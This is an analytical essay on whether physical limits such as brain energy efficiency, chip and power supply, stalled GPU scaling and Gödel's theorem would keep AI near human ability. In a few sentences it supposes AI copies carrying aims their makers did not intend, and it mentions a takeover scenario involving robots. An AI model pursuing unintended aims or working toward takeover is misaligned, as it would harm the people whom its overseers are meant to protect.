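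The practical difficulties are much bigger. Cannell thinks heat and stray radiation would disturb reversible machines so much that they might work well only off Earth, perhaps on the dark side of the Moon. Riedel notes that current chips waste thousands of times kT on each operation, so designers have nothing to gain from reversible logic until they fix other losses. These difficulties are not laws of nature, but they make it reasonable for Cannell to leave reversible machines out of a near-term forecast.

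### How many operations a brain performs

Any estimate of the minimum power also needs a figure for how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods:

- **Mechanisms:** add up what a computer would need to imitate the signalling between neurons. This gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.
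- **Comparison with machines:** find artificial systems that do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scale up. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith took the results from the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range above is not much too low.
- **Physical limits:** work out how many bits the brain could erase on its energy budget. This gave a ceiling of about 7 × 10²¹.
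- **Communication:** infer the amount of computing from how much data moves around the brain.

In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match human performance. That is an estimate of what a computer would need, which could differ from what the brain does. A commenter on the prize announcement made a similar point about treating a brain's operations like a chip's. A person may take minutes to multiply two long numbers, so by the usual measure of computer speed a human brain manages less than one operation a second.

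Landauer's formula puts an upper limit on how many bits the brain can erase per second. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Wolpert thought this was legitimate as a first rough bound, but not good enough for a physics journal, because the brain constantly takes in new information and does many computations at once. A rigorous version would need a large research project. Riedel was convinced by the limit on erasures, and also thought it very reasonable to conclude that a computer could match the brain with fewer than 7 × 10²¹ operations a second.

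Wolpert and Riedel both expected the true number to be much lower. Wolpert pointed to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along an axon. Ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit, and he expected neurons to be much less efficient, though he said he did not know. Riedel noted that most brain activity, such as maintaining cells, produces heat without computing anything. Even the nerves that signal a leg to kick use far more energy than the signal requires.

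Yudkowsky raised the same doubt in the discussion of the prize. A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike and then has to collect them again, and he could not see how that could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse also has to multiply and learn, which by his square-root rule takes many particles. Yudkowsky was not persuaded that this explained the redundancy. By Cannell's rule, 10,000 molecules can represent about 100 distinguishable levels, or between 6 and 7 bits. Seven digital switches could store as much, so only a device that has to count particles needs that many molecules.

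### Why published gaps range from 1.26 to about a million

The minimum power is a simple product:

minimum power = operations per second × bits erased per operation × 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, apply Landauer's limit to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, at 128 bits (two 64-bit numbers) per operation, and get a minimum of 2.37 watts. They compare this with the roughly 3 watts the brain spends on computing and communication, excluding body heat and upkeep, and conclude that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum.

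Almost everything here depends on the figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸, which is more than 6,000 times Carlsmith's. Ma and Guo derive it from an estimate of how much the brain can store, which they get by counting the distinct firing patterns that groups of neurons could produce if the timing of a spike mattered down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, and no known process in a cell could distinguish two spikes that close together. Their second method gives up to 1.72 × 10¹⁸, but only by assuming that every neuron fires as fast as it physically can, up to 2,000 times a second. Cannell estimates that synapses fire about once every two seconds.

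The paper then treats the brain's closeness to Landauer's limit as support for its estimate of the brain's computing power. This is circular, since a high enough estimate will make any machine seem close to the limit. The paper also gives a more cautious storage figure, about 900 times smaller, and with that figure the same formulas give a gap of a factor of more than a thousand.

Now take Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose each erases about 10 bits, a little below DaemonicSigil's 16 for a multiplication. The minimum is

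10¹⁵ × 10 × 3 × 10⁻²¹ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ watts

and the brain's 20 watts is hundreds of thousands of times more.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates how much computing a civilisation's energy could support. His table of efficiencies gives a gap of about six orders of magnitude between the brain and Landauer's limit, close to Yudkowsky's half a million. The brain's row is in whole operations per joule, while Landauer's is in single-bit erasures per joule, and Sharma says the rows are "not strictly commensurable". Dividing one by the other assumes that each operation erases only one bit, so his figure is too high as a like-for-like comparison. It agrees with the calculation above only because he starts from ten times as many operations.

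| Estimate | Operations per second | Bits erased per operation | Minimum power | Brain power used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Guo, main figure | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 128 | 2.37 W | 3 W | 1.26 |
| Ma and Guo, cautious storage figure | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 128 | 0.0026 W | 3 W | about 1,100 |
| Carlsmith's operations, 10 bits each | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 0.00003 W | 20 W | about 700,000 |
| Sharma, central figure | 10¹⁶ | 1 (implied) | 0.00003 W | 20 W | about 700,000 |

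Cannell's count of the brain's operations is close to Carlsmith's. He estimates that the brain uses only 5 to 100 times the minimum energy physically required because he assumes that each operation needs up to 10,000 electronvolts, and then adds the energy for the wiring. Landauer's limit for erasing 10 bits is only about 0.2 electronvolts.

If each operation erased 1,000 bits, which an ordinary digital multiplier might, the gap would be about 7,000-fold. Also using the top of Carlsmith's range would reduce it to about 70-fold, but that requires both numbers to be at their extremes. The brain therefore probably uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of times the thermodynamic minimum energy, and the premise as people usually state it is false. Cannell's narrower claim, that no conventional machine could do the brain's work on much less power, may still be roughly right, but it depends on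 his estimate of the energy a multiplication needs and on a model of wires that failed its clearest test.

### The least energy a neural network needs

Counting bit erasures may be the wrong way to estimate the minimum energy a brain needs. In *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, Tkachenko (2025) calculates the minimum for a network that has no switches and computes by settling into a resting position. Each artificial neuron can be pictured as a sliding part joined by springs to the neurons that feed it. Changing the input makes the network slide to a new resting position, which is the answer.

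The network has exactly one resting position for each input, and all the resting positions have the same energy. If the input changes slowly enough, the network returns all the work that goes into moving it, so running it dissipates no energy. A digital bit is different because it has two stable states. On this account, Landauer's limit applies to that kind of memory, and arithmetic itself need not dissipate any energy.

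Running the network faster takes more energy. At the highest speed that still gives right answers, the minimum is about kT, or 0.026 electronvolts, for each neuron in the widest layer. The number of connections does not matter, because the springs do the multiplying. For a language model with 65 billion adjustable numbers, Tkachenko estimates a minimum of about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token (a word or part of one). Landauer's limit for a digital version is about 10⁻⁸ joules per token, and present hardware uses about 1 joule. During learning, however, setting each adjustable number takes a few kT no matter how slowly the machine works.

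Tkachenko tested the theory by simulating a small network that reads handwritten digits. When the input changed slowly, the work came within 4% of the predicted minimum. Accuracy collapsed once the work fell below the energy scale of random thermal motion.

His mathematics covers simple layered networks, and a brain is not one. As a very loose illustration, though, 100 billion neurons that each settled 100 times a second would need about 4 × 10⁻⁸ watts, hundreds of millions of times less than a brain uses. Setting all of the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses once would take a few millionths of a joule. These figures assume an ideal material. They leave out the energy needed for control, measurement, error correction and holding the learned values in place, which accounts for most of the energy real machines use.

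## Whether physical limits would keep AI near human ability

If Cannell's narrower claim is right, no conventional machine can do a brain's work on much less power than a brain uses. That would limit how much thinking a machine can do per joule, but not the total, because the machine can be given more joules. A brain has to run on about 20 watts because a body has to feed, cool and carry it. A data centre has its own power lines and can draw far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *AI energy use* that Microsoft's Fairwater site will use more power than Los Angeles.

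### What ten gigawatts could run

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips sold in recent years would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. That is for the chips alone, which account for only about 40% of the power an AI data centre uses. Cannell's figure for running one brain-sized agent on present-day hardware is about 1 kilowatt, so the sum is

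10,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,000 watts per copy = 10,000,000 copies

Counting chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimated that the stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and Cannell's design needs about one GPU per copy.

The world's AI chips could run ten million human-level copies if the software existed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models tested on the organisation's own work met its standard for employees. The ten million figure also assumes that every AI chip in the world would run these copies, although Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies don't use much of the world's supply. But that supply is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

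An AI copy that draws 1 kilowatt uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. American industrial customers paid about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023 (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*), so the copy's electricity would cost about $876 a year. At the same price, a brain's 20 watts would cost less than $18. Being 50 times less efficient than a brain therefore adds about $860 a year to the cost of running the copy, which is tiny next to a salary of $60,000.

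The chip costs more than the electricity. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 cost $30,000 in August 2023 and has a useful life of about five years, which works out to $6,000 a year. Chip and electricity together cost about 80 cents an hour, not counting the building, the network and the staff.

Cannell's kilowatt could easily be wrong, so it's worth seeing how the sums change with it:

| Power per copy | Copies on 10 gigawatts | Electricity per copy per year |
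|---|---|---|
| 20 watts (as efficient as a brain) | 500 million | $18 |
| 1 kilowatt (Cannell) | 10 million | $876 |
| 100 kilowatts | 100,000 | $88,000 |
| 7 megawatts (10,000 H100s) | about 1,400 | $6 million |

At 100 kilowatts, a copy would cost about as much as a well-paid professional, though it would work four times the hours. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a case close to the last row, in which each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it, and accepts that a takeover story relying on such robots "basically falls apart". So hardware could in principle keep AI harmless, but only if machines stayed many thousands of times less efficient than brains. Cannell thinks they are already within a factor of about 100.

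### Birds, aeroplanes and copies

People who reject the inference from efficiency often compare birds with aeroplanes. A bird may well use less energy per mile, but an aeroplane gets from London to New York sooner and can carry more. Aircraft designers didn't need to beat the bird's efficiency because they had cheap fuel and could burn a lot of it. Similarly, a brain could be close to the best possible at thinking per joule and still be poor at thinking per dollar or per day.

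The comparison doesn't prove that intelligence has an equivalent of jet fuel, but cheap electricity would be one if the table's second row is roughly right.

Machines also have advantages unrelated to energy. A person takes around twenty years to raise and educate, but a developer can copy a trained network like any other file, and can choose the best one to copy. If one copy learns something useful, the developer can build it into the connection strengths that all the copies use, whereas people have to teach one another. Copies also don't sleep, so each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. Ten million copies would therefore work as many hours as about 44 million employees, which is more than the whole British workforce. The copies would also share the original's faults, including any aim its makers did not intend.

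Cannell accepts that there could be very many copies, but argues that extra hardware would add copies without making any of them think faster. Holding one brain-sized network takes about a thousand GPUs, and once they have fetched a connection strength from memory, a thousand copies can use it almost as easily as one. A million GPUs would run a million copies, but Cannell says no arrangement of them would run one copy a thousand times faster.

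This is a good reply to one scenario, in which a single machine does a century of thinking in a month on today's chips. Some work has to happen in order, because each step depends on the result of the one before. But much work can be divided. Cannell himself says that a thousand copies learning in parallel is almost as good as one mind learning a thousand times faster. In a month, those copies would gather 83 years of experience between them.

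His reply also assumes that a human-level network needs as many connections as a brain. If a hundredth as many were enough, the same chips would have a hundredth as much data to fetch at each step and could run the network much faster. Language models already write faster than anyone can type.

A fast machine might also use methods that a brain can't. A brain has time for only about a hundred successive steps when it recognises an object, but a program that took thousands of steps might need far fewer operations overall. For example, a computer with almost no time to find a sine has to look it up in an enormous table, but with a few hundred steps it can calculate the sine without one. Cannell replies that moving data over long distances wastes energy, so efficient machines will keep to brain-like methods. This objection carries less weight because energy is not the main cost.

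A limit on efficiency doesn't determine how clever each copy of an AI can be, either. People differ enormously in what they can do, even though their brains all use roughly the same power. The owner of a million GPUs could also use them to train one much larger network, though nobody knows how much more capable it would be.

### The claim that chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods for running AI on less precise numbers, has argued since 2015 that hardware will hold AI back. In an earlier online comment, tim_dettmers wrote that silicon could never match the density of computing in a brain because it would overheat. But chips can be spread through a building, so a limit on density doesn't limit what they can do together.

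Dettmers's later argument, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), is harder to answer. It begins with the distance between a chip's arithmetic circuits and its memory. Useful computing has to bring scattered information together, and he says the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. Chips have several layers of fast memory made with the same technology, and the bigger layers are slower only because they are further from the circuits. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they help much less with memory, which by his account now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Engineers could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic circuits, but those circuits would be idle while they waited for data.

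He then argues that designers have run out of ways to get around the problem. In his view, GPU performance for the price stopped improving around 2018, and the gains since then have come from features that can each be added only once. These include 16-bit arithmetic, circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers (tensor cores), faster memory stacked beside the processor, and later 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. His research suggests that going below 4 bits only trades one drawback for another. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

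The last part of the argument is that steady progress in AI will become too expensive, because it takes exponentially growing amounts of computing. For years GPUs also improved exponentially, so costs grew slowly. Without better GPUs, developers have to pay the full exponential cost, and Dettmers concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He argued that a superintelligence could not change this, because it would face the same diminishing returns when it tried to improve chips or itself.

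Dettmers thinks human intelligence has already hit a limit like this. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he argues that her gut could not supply enough energy if brains were any bigger. But he says our ancestors raised the limit by cooking their food. A data centre could similarly raise its energy limit by getting a bigger grid connection.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at the company Together AI, published a reply a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers could get much more out of existing chips. Leading training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users' questions often used less than 10%. He added that the AI models available at the time had been trained on older chips, so their performance did not yet reflect what the newest chips could do.

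Fu's figures allow a gain of at most five times in training, and perhaps ten or twenty times in use. That gain would be useful, but developers can make it only once. Better programming also can't recover all of the idle time, because much of it comes from circuits waiting for memory, which is Dettmers's own complaint.

Dettmers's own work offers a better reason to doubt that progress depends on hardware. Without needing a better chip, he improved a small language model that could fix almost none of the software bugs in a standard test. The model kept getting the names of functions slightly wrong, so he added a search for the nearest real name, which raised its score to 7%. Making sure that it always finished its commands properly raised the score to 14%, and further repairs raised it to 24%. OpenAI's better-known GPT-4o scored about 25% at the time.

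The record of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs supports him more on memory than on arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the trend from the mid-2000s to 2025. The amount of 16-bit arithmetic a dollar buys grew by 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years. The speed at which a dollar's worth of GPU can fetch data from its main memory grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. They also call it implausible that gains from cutting precision could continue. Their curve covers the whole period, including a roughly tenfold jump in 2016 and 2017 from hardware support for 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores, so it can't show whether progress slowed after 2018.

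Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, also predicted that progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors could not shrink any further.

### The prediction a year later

By December 2026 the shorter of Dettmers's two deadlines had arrived, and scaling had not stopped. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping the next generation, Rubin.

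Epoch AI's new index of how well hardware runs AI agents takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Capacity on that index grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. If memory had become an immovable obstacle, the index should have grown more slowly than arithmetic, not faster.

Dettmers was closer to the truth about cost. Since 2024, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. That is about 3.3 times the computing each year on 2.3 times the power, so computing per watt rises by roughly 40%. Most of the growth comes from buying more chips and more electricity, and the chips alone cost tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Epoch AI likewise concluded in an older study that whether scaling could last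 until 2030 would depend on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions. Investors may well stop funding this growth before engineers reach a physical limit, and Dettmers's longer deadline is December 2027, so his prediction could still come true.

Even if chips stopped improving, the existing ones would keep working, and the earlier estimate of ten million copies doesn't depend on better ones. Dettmers himself expects AI to spread throughout the economy. In January 2026 he published a guide to automating one's own work with AI agents, and in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) he and Fu agreed that such agents were already useful. People could misuse such AI, or gradually hand over too many decisions to it, without anyone building a superintelligence.

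### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues tried to work out where conventional chips will stop improving. One of them, Ege Erdil, was also among the winners of the prize for checking Cannell's physics. They considered the two main ways a chip loses energy, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

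Capacitance is how much electric charge a wire stores per volt. For each quantity in the formula, they set the lowest and highest plausible values for an ideal chip. The number of switches, for example, ranges from 30 to 3,000. The low end is based on a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which has about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch at a time. The high end allows for the control circuits that a real chip needs. They then had a computer repeatedly draw values from these ranges and calculate the total each time.

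The central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much circuitry, so the limit for 16-bit operations is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so efficiency could improve 207-fold before reaching the limit. If efficiency grew 40% a year, that would take about sixteen years. The uncertainty is large, and the possible improvement ranges from about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold within one standard deviation of the central estimate.

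This fits Cannell's narrower claim fairly well. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, as Carlsmith's estimate implies, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. At the central estimate of their efficiency limit, conventional chips would then be about 6 times as efficient as a brain when running at 16-bit precision, or about 90 times at 4-bit, which is far below a million times. But a 200-fold gain would let the same 10 gigawatts run two billion copies instead of ten million.

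The true limit could be lower, because Ho and colleagues mostly counted the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and left out the long-distance movement of data to and from memory, which is what concerns Dettmers. It could also be higher, because they excluded reversible, analog and optical designs, as well as chips that compute inside their memory.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) looks beyond today's chips and estimates how much effective compute could grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. The estimate leaves out laws, budgets and other human obstacles. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the paper a rough research note and says it is less confident in the methods than usual.

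Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate, or by about six in total if designers could approach Landauer's limit. That limit allows 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. At 10 erasures per operation, this is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times Forethought's figure for current chips. Ten erasures per operation is an optimistic assumption. At 1,000, which is closer to an ordinary multiplier, the possible improvement falls to about four and a half orders of magnitude.

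Forethought estimated that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude. It put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3% and assumed that this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by 3,000. Some of the hundredfold growth had already happened by late 2025, when AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts, or nearly 1% of the electricity the world generates. The factor of 3,000 would require covering a large part of the planet with solar panels, which people might not allow. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude, but that possibility has very little bearing on this century.

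The estimate for software is the largest, at about twelve orders of magnitude, and has the weakest derivation. Forethought puts a lifetime of human learning at 10²⁴ operations. It supposes that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, based on the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6 and a person were equally capable, the person would have learned 100,000 times more efficiently, which suggests room for at least five orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought adds another four to ten because human learning is itself far from ideal: people spend little of their lives in focused study, and their brains evolved through blind search. The total is nine to fifteen orders, with a midpoint of twelve.

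The first five orders of magnitude depend on how much computation developers choose to use. If they used ten times as much on GPT-6, the estimate would grow by another order without any change in what good software could achieve. Cannell's range for training a human-level AI goes up to 10²⁶ operations, and starting from that figure would leave only three orders. The comparison also ignores the structure a baby's brain inherits from evolution. The other four to ten orders are a judgement that nobody has tested.

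How quickly AI could use up this room for improvement depends on whether software improvements would speed up further ones, which can't be determined from the amount of room. Even if the estimate were too high by nine orders of magnitude, a thousandfold gain would remain, enough for a developer with 100 GPUs to train a system that would otherwise need 100,000.

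## The claim that human understanding cannot be computed

More computation brings a machine closer to human ability only if human thought is a kind of computation. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denied that it is. Both used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that mathematicians can understand things no computer could work out, however large or fast.

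### What computers cannot compute

A problem is computable if a Turing machine could solve it. Alan Turing described this idealised computer in the 1930s. It follows a fixed, finite list of rules one step at a time, and it never runs out of time or memory. It can work out anything an ordinary computer can.

Turing also found precise problems that are not computable. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and no program can correctly tell which will happen in every case. This affects a good deal of mathematics. For example, a program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. It would run forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true and stop if it is false.

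### How to build a Gödel sentence

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so explicit that a computer can check every step of a proof. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. An inconsistent system is useless because anything follows from a contradiction. For every formal system, there is a Turing machine that prints its theorems one after another.

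Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some true statements of arithmetic unproved. The logician Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, gives a compact version of the construction. For a system called F, it goes roughly like this:

1. Give every formula and every proof in F its own number, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers.
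2. Checking whether number y stands for a correct proof of formula number x is routine, so arithmetic can express that relation.
3. Use a substitution trick to construct a formula G which means "no number stands for a proof of formula number g", where g is G's own number.

G therefore amounts to the statement that F has no proof of G. If F did prove G, some number would stand for the proof. Checking that number within F would then prove the opposite of G, making F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G. That is what G states, so G is true. Logicians call G the Gödel sentence of F.

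Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the first. Arithmetic can also express the statement that F is consistent, and F can prove that this statement is equivalent to G. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine is a complete model of a mind:

1. A machine works by definite rules from a finite set of starting assumptions. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system.
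2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine at all.

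Lucas says that adding the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms does not refute his argument, because this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences forever would be following some finite rule, and someone who knew the rule could construct a sentence that the machine had missed.

Turing had objected that beating one machine is a petty triumph when nobody can beat all of them at once. Lucas accepts that machines are better than people at many things, and that the question they cannot answer is rather trivial. But he argues that a single difference is enough to show that minds and machines are not the same.

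He also concedes that a sufficiently complicated machine might begin to have a mind of its own. He would then stop calling it a machine, since nobody could explain what it did from the workings of its parts, and would say that people had found a second way of bringing minds into the world. This concession matters a great deal for AI risk, because an artificial mind would be no safer if we stopped calling it a machine.

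### Penrose's version

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. Until then, as Penrose (1996) recalls in a reply to his critics, his views had been close to "strong AI", the belief that the right program would have a mind. The theorem changed his mind. He made his case in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), using Turing's programs that run forever:

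1. Suppose a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a program never stops. Given a program and its input, A halts if it establishes that the program will run forever. Otherwise A keeps going.
2. Suppose we know that A is sound, meaning that it never halts when it shouldn't.
3. Number all possible programs. Now consider the program that takes any number n and applies A to program n running on input n. This program has a number too; call it k.
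4. Apply A to program k running on input k. That computation is the same as A's own work on the question. If A halted, the computation would have halted as well, and A would have been wrong. Since A is sound, the computation must run forever, and A can never report this.
5. We have just worked out that the computation runs forever, so our methods go beyond A.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm". The word "knowably" makes this more cautious than Lucas's claim. Mathematicians might still be using an algorithm that sometimes gives wrong answers, or a sound one that nobody could recognise as sound. Penrose spends much of the second book trying to rule out both.

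In a talk transcribed in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote* (2018), he said that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. He therefore suggested calling what computers have "artificial cleverness" instead of "artificial intelligence". He compared AI to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that lets a pianist play without thinking about each finger, and he agreed that such systems could do amazing things. He thinks awareness depends on physics that no computer can simulate, and he hopes to find that physics in quantum events inside brain cells.

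His example of understanding in the talk was Goodstein's theorem. If you start with any whole number and alternate between an operation that can make it enormously bigger and one that subtracts 1, you always reach zero eventually. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, yet people can see why it is true. But the usual proof can be carried out in set theory, so a computer that starts from the axioms of set theory can prove it too. The example shows that understanding goes beyond one particular set of rules, which is a much weaker claim than that it goes beyond all of them.

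### Whether people can see that the sentence is true

Lucas says that anyone who follows Gödel's proof can see that the Gödel sentence of a formal system F is true. But the proof shows only that the sentence is true if F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove this conditional too. F lacks only the premise that it is consistent, and a person with no independent reason to believe that premise is in the same position.

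In *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, the computer scientist Aaronson makes the same point by holding people and computers to the same standard. When Penrose says that people can see the truth of the Gödel sentence, he is saying that they can see F is consistent. A computer that is also allowed to assume F is consistent can prove the sentence too. The computer then has a stronger system with its own Gödel sentence, but so does a person who makes the same assumption.

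Nearly everyone is confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but confidence is a poor guide to the consistency of more ambitious systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for mathematics, and then Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives an example in which insight does not help. Adding the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom produces a system that is consistent, and whose Gödel sentence is therefore true, if and only if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was still open when Koellner wrote, so nobody could see then whether that Gödel sentence was true.

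Lucas and Penrose could answer that an ideal mathematician would eventually settle every such case. Koellner replies that this assumes what they set out to prove. No Turing machine can tell, for every formal system, whether it is consistent. If people could, they would already surpass every machine, and Gödel's theorem would add nothing to the argument.

Feferman adds that mathematicians don't always need insight to trust a system. They can often prove that one system is consistent if another they have better reason to trust is consistent, and a computer can check those proofs.

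Lucas discussed the difficulty about consistency at length. He thinks people may assert their own consistency on informal grounds, and that they must assume it to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* answers that having to assume something does not make it true. An engineer could also design a machine to assume its own reliability without proving it.

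C. H. Whiteley objected in 1962 that Lucas's method can be used against Lucas himself. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true, provided Lucas is consistent. So there are also sentences that a person cannot consistently assert but an onlooker can. Penrose calls similar sentences about himself a travesty of his argument, because they resemble the paradox "this sentence is false". He has a point, since Whiteley's sentence, unlike a Gödel sentence, is not an ordinary statement about numbers. But the example still shows that an onlooker can have this advantage without being a different kind of thing.

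### Fallible and finite mathematicians

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and mathematicians make mistakes. The computer scientist McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, gives the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, with a flaw that nobody published until 1890. McDermott therefore accepts Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm, but does not consider it a problem for AI, because a program could be as good at mathematics as people are and still make mistakes as they do.

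Lucas argued that people make mistakes but are not inconsistent machines, because an inconsistent formal system proves everything, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. McDermott replies that this confuses a computer with the statements it prints. A program can follow its instructions perfectly and still print a contradiction about one subject while giving sensible answers about every other. The computer is a formal system only in the sense that exact rules govern how it moves from one internal state to the next, and those rules don't make its statements about the world or mathematics consistent.

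Penrose answers that individual slips do not undermine his argument, because mathematicians can correct them by comparing their work with an ideal of proof that does not depend on any one person. He asks how mere computers could have access to an ideal that lies beyond computation. He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse too.

The warning is overstated, because mathematics can be reliable enough for science without mathematicians being infallible. His question about the ideal is better, but it has an answer. A program could run every other program for longer and longer, labelling each one "never stops" and changing the label if it stops. Every label would eventually be right, even though no program can decide whether any given program will stop. This program would make errors, correct them and get ever closer to a standard that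 no computer can meet. There is no general way to tell when its latest label is final, but mathematicians who accepted Kempe's proof had no way to tell whether their verdict was final either.

McDermott also says he cannot see how "unassailable" mathematical beliefs could be both informal and guaranteed correct, as Penrose wants. Penrose replies that a computer could not have such beliefs, and that this is his whole point. But for this to distinguish people from computers, he has to show that people do have them.

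Real mathematicians are also finite. Aaronson imagines a table that lists everything a person would reply to every question anyone could ask them in a million years. The table is finite, so some computer program could in principle imitate the person perfectly. Penrose replied to this kind of example that the table would have to be exponentially bigger than the person's own memory, and that whoever filled it with correct mathematical answers would need real understanding. The objection about size is reasonable, but it replaces the original claim with a weaker one, that no program of a practical size could imitate a person. That claim is about efficiency, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on it. Nobody has proved that a program that imitates a person would have to be impractically large.

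### Whether people could know their own program

Chalmers thinks it is natural for a believer in AI to hold that people reason soundly and that a formal system F captures everything they can prove. People would then be unable to prove that F is consistent, but that is unsurprising if F is as complicated as a brain.

Penrose finds it incredible that mathematicians could depend on rules they cannot check. In his view, they accept an argument only when they can see that each step is valid. If F consists of simple axioms and rules, they should be able to check each one, conclude that F is sound, and so recognize the truth of a statement that F cannot prove.

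Chalmers answers that F could be a simulation of a whole brain, which would look nothing like a textbook system of logic. A mathematical result guarantees that some set of axioms and rules gives the same answers as the simulation, but a single one of those rules might be as complicated as an entire neural network. A person could reason perfectly well without being able to analyse their own reasoning process. Someone might learn from a brain scan which system they were, but that information would come from outside the system. A machine could learn the same thing about itself from the same scan without contradiction.

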